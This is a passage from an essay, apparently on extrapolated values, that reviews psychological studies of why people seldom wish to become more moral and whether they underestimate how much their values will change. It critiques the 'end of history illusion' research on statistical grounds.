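Riis and colleagues then varied the advertising tagline. When it presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self, rather than enhancing it, interest in improving a fundamental trait rose, and people no longer preferred drugs for the less fundamental traits. The enabling tagline implied that the drug would bring out something already there, which fits the earlier finding that people tend to see good changes in themselves as discoveries. People's willingness to accept an extrapolated value may therefore depend partly on how it is described to them.

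The reluctance may have more to do with taking a pill than with becoming kinder. In *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) gave 293 Americans stories about a 13-year-old bully who is offered a program to increase his empathy, and concluded that the means of improvement matter morally to people. Someone who would refuse a kindness pill might be glad to become kinder by getting to know their neighbors. Idealizing theories rely on information and reflection, which are probably more like getting to know neighbors than like taking a pill.

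### Good enough, too costly or too close to the self

People may have little wish to become more moral because they think they are already good enough, because they expect to be worse off, or because they want to keep traits they see as part of who they are. In extrapolation, a fully informed advisor would correct the first two beliefs if they were false. The wish to stay oneself needn't rest on a mistake, so more information might not weaken it.

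Sun and Goodwin found that people's desire to change differed between moral and other traits even after accounting for how highly they rated themselves, so thinking they are already good enough doesn't fully explain the difference. How much participants wanted to change a moral trait also depended less on their current level of it than it did for other traits. People who admit to being shy usually want to be less shy, but Sun says in the WashU interview that people who admit they aren't especially honest or compassionate often feel no great need to improve.

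In a 2019 draft of the paper, Sun and Goodwin concede that their ratings can't measure how much room for improvement people think they have. A person who "strongly agrees" that she is honest may or may not think she could be more honest. The psychologist Jonathan Berman suggests, in London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, that people think it is very bad to fall below a certain moral level but see no obligation to rise above it. If so, even a person with a low rating could feel they had done enough.

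Sun and Berman (2025), in *What's in It for Me?*, tested the explanations against each other in four studies of 110 to 303 people each in the United Kingdom. They measured how deficient people thought they were in each trait and what they expected to gain by improving it. People saw fewer deficiencies in their moral traits, which partly explains their lack of interest in improving them. But among traits in which people saw themselves as equally deficient, they most wanted to improve those they expected to help them achieve their goals, such as intelligence and efficiency, or make them happier, such as anxiety and sociability. Expected gains in meaning, social connection or status mattered less.

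Sun and Berman report that people expected moral improvement to raise their well-being, but expected other improvements to raise it more. The drawback of moral improvement is therefore relative, since a person with limited time and willpower who works on being fairer has less of both for becoming calmer. In the first study, Sun and Berman's description of morality included self-sacrifice. They worried that this made morality sound burdensome, so they left it out of the next study.

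Gander and Wagner found much the same thing on a larger scale. They tested how well each of five attributes of the 24 strengths, on its own, predicted the wish for more of a strength. The table gives the change in this wish, in standard deviations, when the attribute rises by one standard deviation, controlling for how much of the strength people already had and how happy they were.

| Attribute of the strength | German-speaking sample | English-speaking sample |
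|---|---|---|
| How closely it goes with moral character | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| How closely it goes with well-being | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| How much people believe it adds to well-being | not asked | 0.18 |
| How much the person's region values it | no clear effect | 0.09 |
| How much of it the average person has | no clear effect | no clear effect |

All the effects are modest. When Gander and Wagner entered the attributes together, the link with moral character was no longer a predictor, but the link with well-being still was in both samples. The moral strengths tended to be less closely linked to well-being, so people's weak wish for them may largely be a weak wish for traits that seem unlikely to make them happier. However many people took part, moral character and well-being each have only 24 scores here, one per strength, which isn't many for separating two attributes that tend to go together.

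The evidence that people leave their moral traits alone to protect their sense of self is more mixed. That is the natural explanation for the pill results, since people avoided improving the traits they thought fundamental. But people also thought mood more fundamental than 15 of the other 18 traits, and becoming less depressed was the second most popular change in Reynolds's figures. If people left honesty alone mainly to protect the self, they should have left mood alone too. They may, however, see depression as foreign to the self and getting rid of it as restoring who they are, which would also explain why the "enabling" taglines worked.

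Sun and Berman tested this explanation by asking people to imagine improving one trait enough to notice it in daily life, and to say how their other traits would change. If many other traits depend on a trait, changing it would change the whole person, so people who want to stay themselves should avoid changing it. The results didn't support this explanation, or the opposite idea that people prioritize such traits because improving them would improve the rest. But Riis and colleagues used a different measure. A trait can seem fundamental to who someone is without having much effect on their other traits, so Sun and Berman's result doesn't rule out some self-protection.

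Friends' priorities for how participants should change closely matched the participants' own, even though a friend has good reason to want more honesty and compassion from someone and isn't protecting their own identity by leaving that person unchanged. Reynolds suggests that the friends chose the changes most likely to make the participant's life happier. If so, the low priority of moral change isn't simply selfishness, since people apply the same standard to those they care about.

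On the whole, the data better support the two explanations that rest on beliefs, and those beliefs may well be wrong. In Gander and Wagner's German-speaking sample, a partner, friend or relative who had known the participant for 20 years on average also rated them. These ratings agreed fairly well with the participants' own for spirituality (a correlation of 0.61) but hardly at all for honesty (0.17), so at least one of the two people must often be wrong about how honest the participant is.

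*Are moral people happier?* (Sun, Wu and Goodwin, 2025) compared people's reports of their own well-being with their moral reputations, as judged by close friends and relatives of American students and by coworkers of 711 Chinese employees. People with better moral reputations generally reported greater well-being. This doesn't show that becoming more moral makes anyone happier, since happy people may find it easier to be kind. The study also didn't compare moral improvement with becoming less anxious. But if moral improvement benefits people more than they expect, a fully informed advisor would probably want more of it for them than they now want.

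### Wishes that follow present values

Almost all of this research concerns traits, while extrapolation concerns values. Honesty is a trait if someone tends to tell the truth, and a value if telling the truth matters to them. In *Integrating content and structure aspects of the self*, Roccas, Sagiv and colleagues (2014) found that 337 students reported smaller gaps between how they were and how they would like to be in their values than in their traits. Another 80 students thought values were harder to change than traits.

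In one study, 99 high school students reported their traits and values, and how much they wished to change them. Their values predicted which traits they wanted to change, but their traits didn't predict which values they wanted to change. This makes sense if people judge the rest of themselves by their values. A lazy student who values achievement will want to be less lazy, but is unlikely to want to care less about achievement. The sample was small and young, though, and nobody seems to have asked adults the same question on the scale of the research on traits.

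If the pattern holds, the condition that people become more like the people they wish they were would bring their habits closer to their present values and leave those values mostly unchanged. Spirituality is a good example. Gander and Wagner found that it was the only strength that people wanted more of the more they already had, and people with little of it rarely wanted more. Gander and Wagner also cite earlier research in which people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, were more eager than other people to increase it.

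Thielmann and de Vries (2021), in *Who wants to change and how?*, likewise find that people don't want to improve on every socially desirable trait they lack. Jim, the racist in the earlier experiments, fits this pattern because he wants to lose his pull towards equality and not his racism. If he changed only as he wished, he would become a more consistent racist. Only Yudkowsky's other conditions, such as knowing more, could change his mind.

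But people can't always change only the trait they had in mind. In the study by Hannikainen and colleagues, participants who worked on their empathy also shifted in their moral foundations, the basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, on which people base moral judgments. They moved towards the outlook typical of liberals, which centers on harm and fairness to individuals. Some of them may have wanted only to understand other people better and ended up with more liberal moral views as well.

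## How much people expect their own values to change

The participants who worked on their empathy and became more liberal may not have expected this change. People asked whether they would disown their extrapolated values face a similar difficulty, because they first have to guess what those values would be. People tend to expect their values to stay roughly the same, even though they remember having changed a good deal.

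Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) named this pattern in *The End of History Illusion*, which reports six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They define the illusion as a tendency to underestimate future change, but most of their data show only that people expect less change than others recall. Judging whether people really underestimate it depends on longitudinal studies, measurement error and a dispute over life satisfaction.

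### Looking ahead and looking back over the same ten years

In the main studies, Quoidbach and colleagues first asked participants to describe themselves as they were at the time, then randomly assigned them to be predictors or reporters. Predictors answered the same questions as they thought they would in ten years, and reporters answered as they would have ten years earlier.

The researchers compared predictors of one age with reporters ten years older. For example, 30-year-olds predicted how much they would change by 40, and 40-year-olds reported how much they had changed since 30. They made this comparison for 41 ten-year periods, from ages 18–28 to 58–68. If people foresaw and remembered their changes accurately, and the two generations changed equally, the average predicted change should match the average reported change. The end of history illusion is the gap between these two averages.

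A gap between predicted and reported change could mean that people underestimate how much they will change or overestimate how much they have changed. It could also mean that the older group lived through more eventful years, since a 40-year-old in 2012 was looking back on 2002 to 2012 and a 30-year-old was looking ahead to 2022.

The researchers measured absolute change, which is the size of a change regardless of its direction. Suppose Maria rates the importance of security at 6 now and expects to rate it 4 in ten years, while she expects stimulation to rise from 3 to 5 and her other eight values to stay the same. Her score is the average of the ten differences, (2 + 2) / 10 = 0.4. If the researchers had measured directional change, which counts gains as positive and losses as negative, her two changes would have canceled out to zero. Two people with the same absolute change score may expect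 their values to change in opposite directions.

### The study of values

In the values study, 2,717 participants with an average age of 38.6 rated the importance of ten basic values from Schwartz's inventory, such as hedonism, success and security. Predictors expected less change than reporters ten years older recalled, with a standardized coefficient of −0.46. If the two groups were about the same size, the predictors' average was roughly 0.9 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference.

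Older participants recalled or predicted less change in their values than younger ones, and the gap between predicted and recalled change was smaller among them. It was still −0.34 among the oldest participants (predictors aged 50 and over and reporters aged 60 and over). The table compares this study with two others of the same design. A more negative number means a wider gap.

| What people judged | Participants | Everyone | Oldest group | Men | Women |
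|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 | gap did not vary with age | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Values | 2,717 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

Quoidbach and colleagues don't explain why the gap was so much wider for values. A prediction about one's own values may be partly a promise. Someone who says that honesty will matter less to her in ten years seems to be admitting that it doesn't matter very much to her now, while someone who expects to lose interest in jazz makes no such admission. This would fit Molouki and Bartels's finding that people mostly expected their moral traits to stay the same. If so, people who say "I would never think that" may be expressing loyalty to a value more than predicting what they will think.

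### Personality, favorite things and a concert

In the personality study, participants filled in a ten-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits. Two smaller studies followed. In one, 613 people made both judgments, looking back and looking ahead, and the gap between reported and predicted change remained, so it couldn't have come from separate groups understanding the questions differently. In the other, 1,163 people rated how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would. The gap appeared again, so it doesn't arise only because people hesitate to predict specific changes.

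The preferences study was meant to reduce memory errors. People may misremember how outgoing they used to be, but they can probably remember who their best friend was. Participants named their best friend and their favorite music, food, hobby and kind of vacation. Some then said whether each was different ten years ago, and others said whether each would be different in ten years. Those looking back reported more differences than those looking ahead predicted.

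This result depends partly on how the researchers scored the answers. According to the supplement, participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which Quoidbach and colleagues reduced to "same" or "different". On the original scale, the coefficient was only −0.06, though still statistically reliable.

In the last study, 170 people recruited through an online marketplace said what they would pay for a concert ticket. One group would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favorite band in ten years. The other group would pay an average of $80 to see a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favorite ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future chances to enjoy their present tastes. But the prices were hypothetical, and a band that people loved ten years ago may have declined since,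 which would lower the second figure even if listeners' tastes hadn't changed.

### Comparing memories with measured change

The strongest evidence that people's predictions were wrong comes from a separate sample of 3,808 Americans. They filled in a personality questionnaire in 1995–1996 and again in 2004–2006, so the researchers could measure how much they changed without relying on memory.

The American questionnaire used different scales, so the researchers couldn't compare the amounts of change directly. Instead, they used an intraclass correlation to measure how closely each pair of scores agreed. A higher correlation means less change. It is 1 if everyone's two scores are identical, and it falls if scores shift up or down or if people change places in the ranking.

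| Pair of personality scores | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Americans measured twice, about nine years apart | 0.52 |
| French reporters, now and as they recalled themselves | 0.51 |
| French predictors, now and as they expected to be | 0.65 |

The change the reporters recalled almost matched the change measured in the Americans, but the predictors expected less. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people remember past changes fairly accurately and underestimate future ones.

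The comparison assumes that French television viewers and Americans change at about the same rate, and that two different questionnaires are equally reliable. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, written for the British Psychological Society days after the article appeared, Jarrett (2013) complained that the research relied on people's memories of themselves and lacked data on actual change. The American sample partly addresses this for personality, but the researchers made no such comparison for values, where the gap was widest. The values study alone therefore can't show whether the predictors expected too little change or the reporters remembered too much.

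### The participants and a puzzle in the numbers

Except in the concert study, the participants came from the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a series on the French channel France 2 that invited viewers to take part in research. Quoidbach and colleagues explain in their data archive that they offered no payment but promised participants feedback on their well-being. About 80 percent of these participants were women. People drawn to a program about happiness may think about changing themselves more than most people do, which might make them recall more change and also hope for more.

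The supplement also lists participants by age. In the column for the values study, the numbers of reporters and predictors are identical at every age from 28 to 58, with 105 of each at 28, 101 at 29 and 141 at 30. Random assignment would almost never produce 31 matches in a row. If researchers tossed a coin to assign each of 200 people, they would get exactly 100 in each group only about 6 percent of the time. Most likely, everyone aged 28 to 58 answered as both a predictor and a reporter.

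But the headings in the list are probably wrong. The column labeled as the personality study adds up to 7,130, the exact size of the preferences study. The column with identical numbers adds up to 7,420, close to the personality study's 7,519 and far from the values study's 2,717. The column labeled as the preferences study adds up to 2,945, and its average age is 38.6, the same as in the values study. Its numbers of reporters and predictors differ from age to age, as expected under random assignment.

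So the values study probably did assign people at random, although its total is 228 too high and the article doesn't explain why. It is less clear that the personality study did, because it may have had about 4,400 participants, most of whom both predicted and reported change. That wouldn't overturn its result, because the follow-up in which 613 people openly did both also found a gap. If the last column belongs to the values study, the figure for its oldest group comes from 212 predictors and only 83 reporters.

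### Why people might expect so little change

Quoidbach and colleagues suggested two causes but tested neither. The first is that most people think their personalities are attractive, their values admirable and their preferences wise, so they don't want to consider losing them. They also like to believe that they know themselves, and the prospect of change threatens that belief.

The second explanation is that imagining a future self is harder than remembering a past one, because it means making something up rather than piecing together something that happened. People often treat things that come easily to mind as likely, so when they struggle to imagine how their values could change, they may conclude that their values won't.

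If people can't picture the change, an advisor could help by describing their extrapolated values and how they would come to hold them. If people are protecting values they admire, a vivid description might make them more defensive.

*Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) provides some evidence on the first cause. Guo and Spina asked 82 British students and 135 Chinese students in Macau to rate ten of Schwartz's values as they were now, and either as they had been ten years earlier or as they would be ten years later.

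| Average absolute change per value | Recalled | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| British students | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The gap appeared only among the British students, who expected about as much change as the other group but recalled more. They also felt further from their past selves, which partly accounted for a similar gap when the researchers asked how much students had changed as a person. A measure of how favorably students compared themselves with others didn't explain the cultural difference, which counts somewhat against the first cause.

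Guo and Spina suggest that Westerners may overestimate past change instead of underestimating future change. But the students were about 20, so they were comparing themselves with children of about 10, and it is hard to know how much change they should have remembered. When the researchers asked directly how much their values would change, the British also expected less change than the Chinese (3.83 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale), so low British forecasts may explain part of the gap between remembered and predicted change.

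People may also rely on general beliefs about aging. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect either trait to change over the next ten. This roughly matches how those traits usually develop, so predicting little change isn't always a mistake. But these beliefs can also be wrong. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about, although it changes as much as many of those things.

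### Which values people expect to grow

Quoidbach and colleagues measured only how much people expected their values to change. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) examined the direction of the change people expected. In their first three studies, 414 British students, nearly all women, rated the importance of values in the past, present and future.

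Students expected most of their values to become more important, including both self-transcendence values, such as equality and helpfulness, and self-enhancement values, such as power and wealth. In Schwartz's theory these two groups of values conflict, and when researchers follow people over time, an increase in one usually goes with a decrease in the other. Students seemed not to expect this trade-off. Conservation values, such as obedience and respect for tradition, were the only ones they did not clearly expect to become more important.

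Students expected self-transcendence values to grow less in the future than they had so far, which resembles the end of history illusion. They expected only a weak slowdown for self-enhancement values, and none in the first study.

Foad and colleagues also compared each value's importance with that of the student's other values. From past to future, self-enhancement became relatively more important and conservation less so. Older people generally give more weight to conservation and less to openness, so students whose values change in the usual way may be wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. In a fourth study, of 520 adults aged up to 65, older people showed signs of being more aware of the conflicts between values.

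Asking about past and future values also affected how people rated their present ones. Students who rated their past, present and future values gave openness values an average present rating of 5.02, compared with 4.03 among students who rated only the present. People's current values, the starting point for any extrapolation, aren't perfectly fixed either.

### Expecting others to change more

People do expect change when they think about others. In *You'll change more than I will*, Renoult, Kopp and colleagues (2016) asked 134 students in Ottawa, average age 19, to rate from 1 to 7 how much they liked 12 things associated with the young, such as adventure vacations, and 12 associated with the old, such as playing bridge. The students also rated how much they expected to like them at 70, how much a typical student of their own age and sex would like them now and at 70, and how much a 70-year-old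 likes them today.

The last column gives the change the students expected as a share of the gap between the present rating and their rating for a 70-year-old today.

| Kind of thing | Whose taste | Now | At 70 | A 70-year-old today | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with the young | Own | 4.88 | 3.34 | 2.57 | 67% |
| Associated with the young | Typical peer's | 5.56 | 3.31 | 2.57 | 75% |
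| Associated with the old | Own | 3.81 | 4.52 | 5.40 | 45% |
| Associated with the old | Typical peer's | 3.58 | 4.86 | 5.40 | 70% |

The students expected their own tastes to change, but less than their peers' tastes. For things associated with the young, this is mostly because they saw their own tastes as already less typical of young people, while expecting to end up with almost the same tastes as their peers. For things associated with the old, they also expected to move less of the way toward the tastes typical of older people.

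The study can't show that the students were wrong about themselves, because the figures for today's 70-year-olds are the students' guesses, and students may overestimate how much old people like bridge. But if most of the students expect to change less than a typical student, they can't all be right. In a later study of 67 people, *Predicting our own and others' future preferences*, participants expected themselves to change least, someone close to them to change more, and a typical peer to change most.

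Renoult and colleagues suggest that people should imagine a typical peer's future, or how an old person lives now, before predicting their own future. The same approach might help people predict their extrapolated values. Someone who can't imagine changing her mind about religion might find it easier to estimate how often people like her would change theirs if they learned more.

### Expecting others to come round

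People also expect other people's views to move towards their own. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics and what they expected others to think in the future, mostly in 20 years. On every topic, most people predicted that their own side would gain. The share ranged from 64 percent for liking professional basketball to 90 percent for whether humans cause climate change and 91 percent for supporting or opposing President Trump. If people's predictions were unrelated to their own views, the share should be about 50 percent.

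Among people who wanted easier access to abortion, 91 percent expected more Americans to want this in 20 years, compared with 47 percent of those who wanted access to be harder. The two groups may have interpreted the same trends differently.

As well as assuming that others already agree with them, people expect that agreement to grow. In a second study of 602 people, Trump's supporters thought that 49 percent of the survey's participants supported him and that 57 percent would in a year. His opponents put the figures at 37 and 29 percent. Participants' own views affected their predictions even when they could earn money for accuracy.

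Rogers and colleagues also asked people in four countries whether most citizens would be on the left, on the right or in the middle in 20 years. Overall, 62 percent named their own position, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The tendency was clear in China, Japan and the United Kingdom but not statistically reliable in the Netherlands.

The researchers think this happens because people believe they see the world objectively, and so assume that those who disagree are missing something they could discover with time. In one experiment, some participants wrote down why a sensible person might share their preference for Apple or Android phones, while others wrote down why a sensible person might prefer the rival. Of the first group, 85 percent expected their own system to be more popular in five years, compared with 70 percent of the second. The exercise had also made the first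 group see their preference as more objective.

Someone who thinks this way would probably also expect extrapolation to confirm their values. If others will agree once they have had time to learn, giving everyone more knowledge should lead them to agree sooner. People on both sides of the abortion debate could therefore welcome Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate the wishes of all humankind, because each side would expect the result to favor it. They can't both be right, so at least one side would be surprised.

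This is an inference, since Rogers and colleagues asked participants to predict the public's future opinions, not their own future views or what anyone would think after ideal reflection. But the experiment with phones suggests that considering the case for the other side, even in only two or three sentences, makes people less sure that public opinion will move toward their views.

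## Whether people really underestimate how much they will change

People recall more change in their past than they expect in their future, and this gap was widest for values, which suggests that they underestimate how much their values will change. But part of the gap would appear even if people predicted as well as anyone could, because two statistical effects make predicted change look too small.

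### The best guess is often no change

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the first effect on his blog soon after the 2013 article appeared. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a psychological statistics blog, illustrates it with someone who scores 50 on an extraversion scale from 0 to 100. He expects to change by about 15 points in the next ten years, but he can't tell whether he'll become more or less outgoing. His best single forecast is therefore 50, halfway between 35 and 65. A researcher who subtracts his present score from this forecast gets zero, although he expects to change by about 15 points.

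The same thing happens when the change could be of any size. Suppose the possible changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If change is as likely up as down, the best forecast, which is the average of all the possible changes, is zero. But the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is √(2/π), or about 0.8 standard deviations. The table also includes cases in which the person has reason to expect change in one direction.

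| Average change the person rightly expects | Predicted change, scored from the forecast | Average size of the change that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.02 |

The shortfall is largest for people who see no reason to expect change in one direction over the other, and almost disappears for people with a definite direction in mind. People who look back usually know which way they changed, so their answers don't shrink in this way. Ellenberg thought the mistake "kills a big chunk of the paper". According to the post, readers of his blog reanalyzed the data sets that allowed it, and the illusion largely disappeared. The post still describes it as plausible that people underestimate change, but says the effect is probably much smaller and more fragile than the article suggested.

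The preferences study has a similar problem. In a post on Big Think, David Berreby describes someone who expects to change a lot but says no when asked, one by one, whether their preferences in food, music, hobbies, friends and vacations will change. That person is reasoning correctly, because if each of the five has a 40 percent chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer every time, even though two of them will change on average. This may be why the gap between predicted and reported change was so much smaller on the original four-point scale, which let people express some doubt, than after Quoidbach and colleagues had reduced the answers to "same" or "different".

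Only one of the 2013 follow-up studies answers the objection. It asked people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", so someone who expected to change but didn't know how could answer "a lot". The gap between reported and predicted change still appeared. But people may answer this question by picturing their most likely future self and noticing that it looks much like their present one, which brings the problem back. The study also asked about change in general, not change in values, as Jarrett noticed at the time.

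Guo and Spina asked students directly how much their values would change. The British and Chinese students both averaged near the middle of the scale, so neither group seems to have thought its values had finished changing.

The objection also affects how to ask people about extrapolated values. If someone is asked what she would value after learning everything, her best single answer may well be what she values now. She could give that answer and still think she would probably change her mind about something important. A researcher would learn more by asking how likely she thinks she would be to reject each of her present values.

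### Error that looks like change

The second effect comes from measurement error. Suppose Maria's commitment to security is really 5 on a nine-point scale, both now and in ten years. Her answers vary with her mood and how she reads the question, with a standard deviation of about one point. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and its average size is 0.8 × 1.41, or about 1.1 points. A study that measured absolute change would report that people like Maria had shifted by about 1.1 points, even though their values had not changed.

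This error mostly doesn't affect predicted change, because Maria rates her present and future values in one sitting. If she says 6 instead of 5 for the present, she'll probably say 6 for the future too, and the error cancels out. The same goes for recalled change. So change that researchers measure on two separate occasions will usually look larger than predicted or recalled change. The error affects directional change less, since upward and downward errors average out across a large group.

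This weakens the best evidence in the 2013 article, the contrast between the intraclass correlations of 0.52 for Americans measured twice and 0.65 for the French predictors. Suppose the American questionnaire would correlate only 0.8 with itself if nobody had changed, which is realistic for a short questionnaire. Dividing 0.52 by 0.8 to remove the error gives 0.65, the same as the predictors' figure. On that assumption, the predictors were right and the people looking back remembered too much change. The calculation is rough and 0.8 is only an illustration, but it shows how little error it takes to reverse the conclusion.

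### Following the same people over time

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, asked two groups of young Americans to predict how much they would change, then surveyed them again later. The first group was 155 college students, average age 22, who answered in December 2013 and again a year later. The second was 203 students about to graduate, who answered in May 2016 and again that September. Four months is short, but the researchers chose a period in which everyone in the group would go through a major life change.

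At the start, participants rated their personality and values and predicted the ratings they would give at the end. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. The second group also answered ten factual questions each time, such as how many of the world's tallest buildings are in the United States, and completed an extra personality questionnaire. This gave six sets of results. The table shows the average effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) across them. A negative number means the first of the two amounts was smaller.

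| Comparison | Size of the change, ignoring direction | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted against actual | −0.72 | 0.22 |
| Recalled against actual | −0.51 | −0.03 |
| Predicted against recalled | −0.18 | 0.30 |

People changed much more than they had predicted, and more than they recalled. On average, though, they improved less than they had expected. Their recall of past improvement was about right, although the first group recalled more than had occurred.

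The two largest numbers are the least trustworthy. Both compare ratings from one sitting with ratings from two, so measurement error pushes both down, and the best-guess problem lowers the first one further. When Molouki and colleagues compared prediction with recall, each from a single sitting, the difference was only −0.18. This comparison is the closest to the 2013 studies, and the best-guess problem alone could produce a difference of that size.

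The problem affects even the factual questions. Someone with a 50% chance of knowing each answer will get scores on two different sets of ten questions that differ by about 1.8 on average, without having learned or forgotten anything.

The evidence that people overestimate their net improvement is stronger. Sensible forecasts will be wrong about many individuals, but their average across a group should match the average outcome. In the first group, people predicted that their personality ratings would rise over the year by an average of about 5.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the ratings rose by about 0.3. The 78 people whose ratings fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points and dropped by 12.3. The other 77 had predicted a rise of 7.7 points and rose by 13.1.

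Molouki and colleagues conclude that people specifically overlook the possibility of getting worse, because predictions were further off among those who declined than among those who improved (15.9 points against 5.3). But a gap like this follows almost automatically from the average optimism. If all 155 people had predicted the same gain of 5.7 points, those who declined would have been off by about 18 points and those who improved by about 7. People did have some foresight, since those who improved had predicted about twice as much improvement as those who declined. In an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, Urminsky calls the finding a "positivity bias" rather than an end of history illusion, and that seems a fair description of what the study can support.

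### A more reliable scale, and the results for values

The extra ten-item personality questionnaire, also used in the 2013 studies, was the only one of the six measures that didn't follow the general pattern for the size of change. The researchers gave it and the five-item personality questionnaire to another 215 people twice, two weeks apart. Scores from the two sessions correlated 0.92 for the ten-item questionnaire and 0.80 for the five-item one.

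The size of the apparent change follows from these correlations. If two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*)), measured in standard deviations of the original scores. The average apparent change over a fortnight is about half a standard deviation for the five-item scale and about 0.3 for the ten-item scale. If people underestimate change on a noisy scale but not on a more precise one, the noise probably explains some of the underestimation.

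This one exception is weak evidence. The two scales also differed in format, since one used a slider from 0 to 100 and the other a choice of seven numbers. It is much easier to repeat an answer of 5 out of 7 than to return a slider to exactly 63. The ten-item scale also appeared only in the four-month study, in which people had little time to change. Molouki and colleagues say the discrepancy needs closer study.

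Participants rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values on a nine-point scale. In both groups, the predicted and recalled changes in values were smaller than the actual change. Molouki and colleagues don't report the scale's test-retest reliability, so we can't tell how much of the gap is measurement error. It could be a lot, because each value was measured with a single question.

Participants also predicted that their values would improve overall, which mostly didn't happen. Predictions were further off for people whose ratings fell than for people whose ratings rose, and the gap was about 0.56 points in the first group of participants and 0.28 in the second. Since actual changes roughly canceled out for most measures, this implies that participants were slightly too optimistic about their values, on average by about half the gap, or 0.28 and 0.14 points out of nine.

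"Improvement" here oddly means any increase in nine of the ten values, including power. The researchers chose these nine by asking 100 other people how pleased they would be if each value became more or less important to them. People liked the idea of an increase in all nine, but had no clear preference on conformity, so the researchers left it out. Participants in the second group also judged for themselves whether each change was for the better, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

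By this measure, someone who comes to care more about power and equally less about benevolence hasn't changed on balance, and someone who rates everything as more important has improved. In Schwartz's theory, however, values change when their ranking changes. Much like the British students in the research by Foad and colleagues, the students expected to care more about nearly everything. We don't learn whether they would have foreseen a change in their priorities.

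### The dispute over life satisfaction

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used the American survey that had supplied the comparison in 2013, which by then had three waves about nine years apart. In each wave, people rated their current life, their life ten years earlier, and the life they expected to have ten years later, from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). The analysis covered 2,390 people, who were 55 on average at the second wave.

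Average satisfaction hardly changed across the three waves, at 7.91, 7.98 and 7.94. But at the second wave, people on average recalled their past satisfaction as 7.45 and expected it to be 8.20 in the future. Younger and middle-aged people expected too much improvement, while people over 60 expected too much decline. Harris and Busseri also compared the size of each person's predicted and actual change, ignoring direction. They found that 37.7 percent had predicted the right amount of change, 26.4 percent too much and 35.9 percent too little. They concluded that the end of history illusion doesn't describe most people.

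Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that a stable average can hide a great deal of individual change, just as the average height of a skyscraper's elevators barely varies though each one is constantly moving. They reanalyzed the survey with a larger sample of 3,909 people and found that individuals had underestimated the size of their change by 0.15 points. The underestimate appeared among people from their early 40s to their early 70s.

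Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that they had looked at individuals from the start, and that the real difference was between absolute change and directional change, which distinguishes improvement from decline. Using absolute change, they reproduced the other side's result in their own sample, where people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points but experienced 0.97. Once they counted direction, people had overestimated their improvement by 0.26 points.

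Both sides describe the data correctly, and the percentages for individuals can support either one. Most people did not underestimate how much they would change, but 58 percent of those who misjudged the amount did. According to Harris and Busseri, these were mainly people who had predicted no change, which is what someone unsure of the direction of change should predict.

The results by age look even more like the best-guess problem. Busseri and Harris give the average shortfall for each decade of life and the direction in which people were wrong.

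| Age when predicting | Experienced minus predicted change, ignoring direction | Average error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30s | −0.08 | Expected too much improvement |
| 40s | 0.15 | Expected too much improvement |
| 50s | 0.21 | Expected too much improvement |
| 60s | 0.27 | About right |
| 70 and over | −0.05 | Expected too much decline |

People in their 60s had the largest shortfall, yet on average they were right about where their lives were heading. The youngest and oldest groups, who expected a definite rise or fall, had no shortfall. This is what we would expect if the first objection is right, since people's forecasts understate the size of change most when they have no particular direction in mind.

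Measurement error is also a problem for the reply. The experienced change of 0.97 comes from two interviews nine years apart, while the predicted change of 0.82 comes from one. Ratings from neighboring waves correlated at 0.46 and 0.52. If people's satisfaction had changed in lasting ways and they had reported it without error, the correlation over the full eighteen years should have been about 0.46 × 0.52, or 0.24, but it was 0.45. Most of the change between waves was therefore probably error or temporary ups and downs.

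Error lowers all three correlations equally, so dividing 0.24 by 0.45 gives a rough estimate of the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects something lasting, about 0.53. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which makes the typical error about one point. In the example of Maria, error of that size produced an apparent shift of 1.1 points. That shift is slightly larger than the 0.97 that people actually showed, presumably because whole-number ratings don't follow a neat bell curve. So error and passing moods could account for nearly all the change that people supposedly failed to predict, and certainly for a difference of 0.15.

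Quoidbach and colleagues could fairly reply that a passing change is still a change, since a man who is miserable in 2014 because of a divorce is less satisfied than he was in 2005. But he couldn't have predicted that in 2005, and a bad year he recovers from is a poor model of a change in values.

### Japan and the United States

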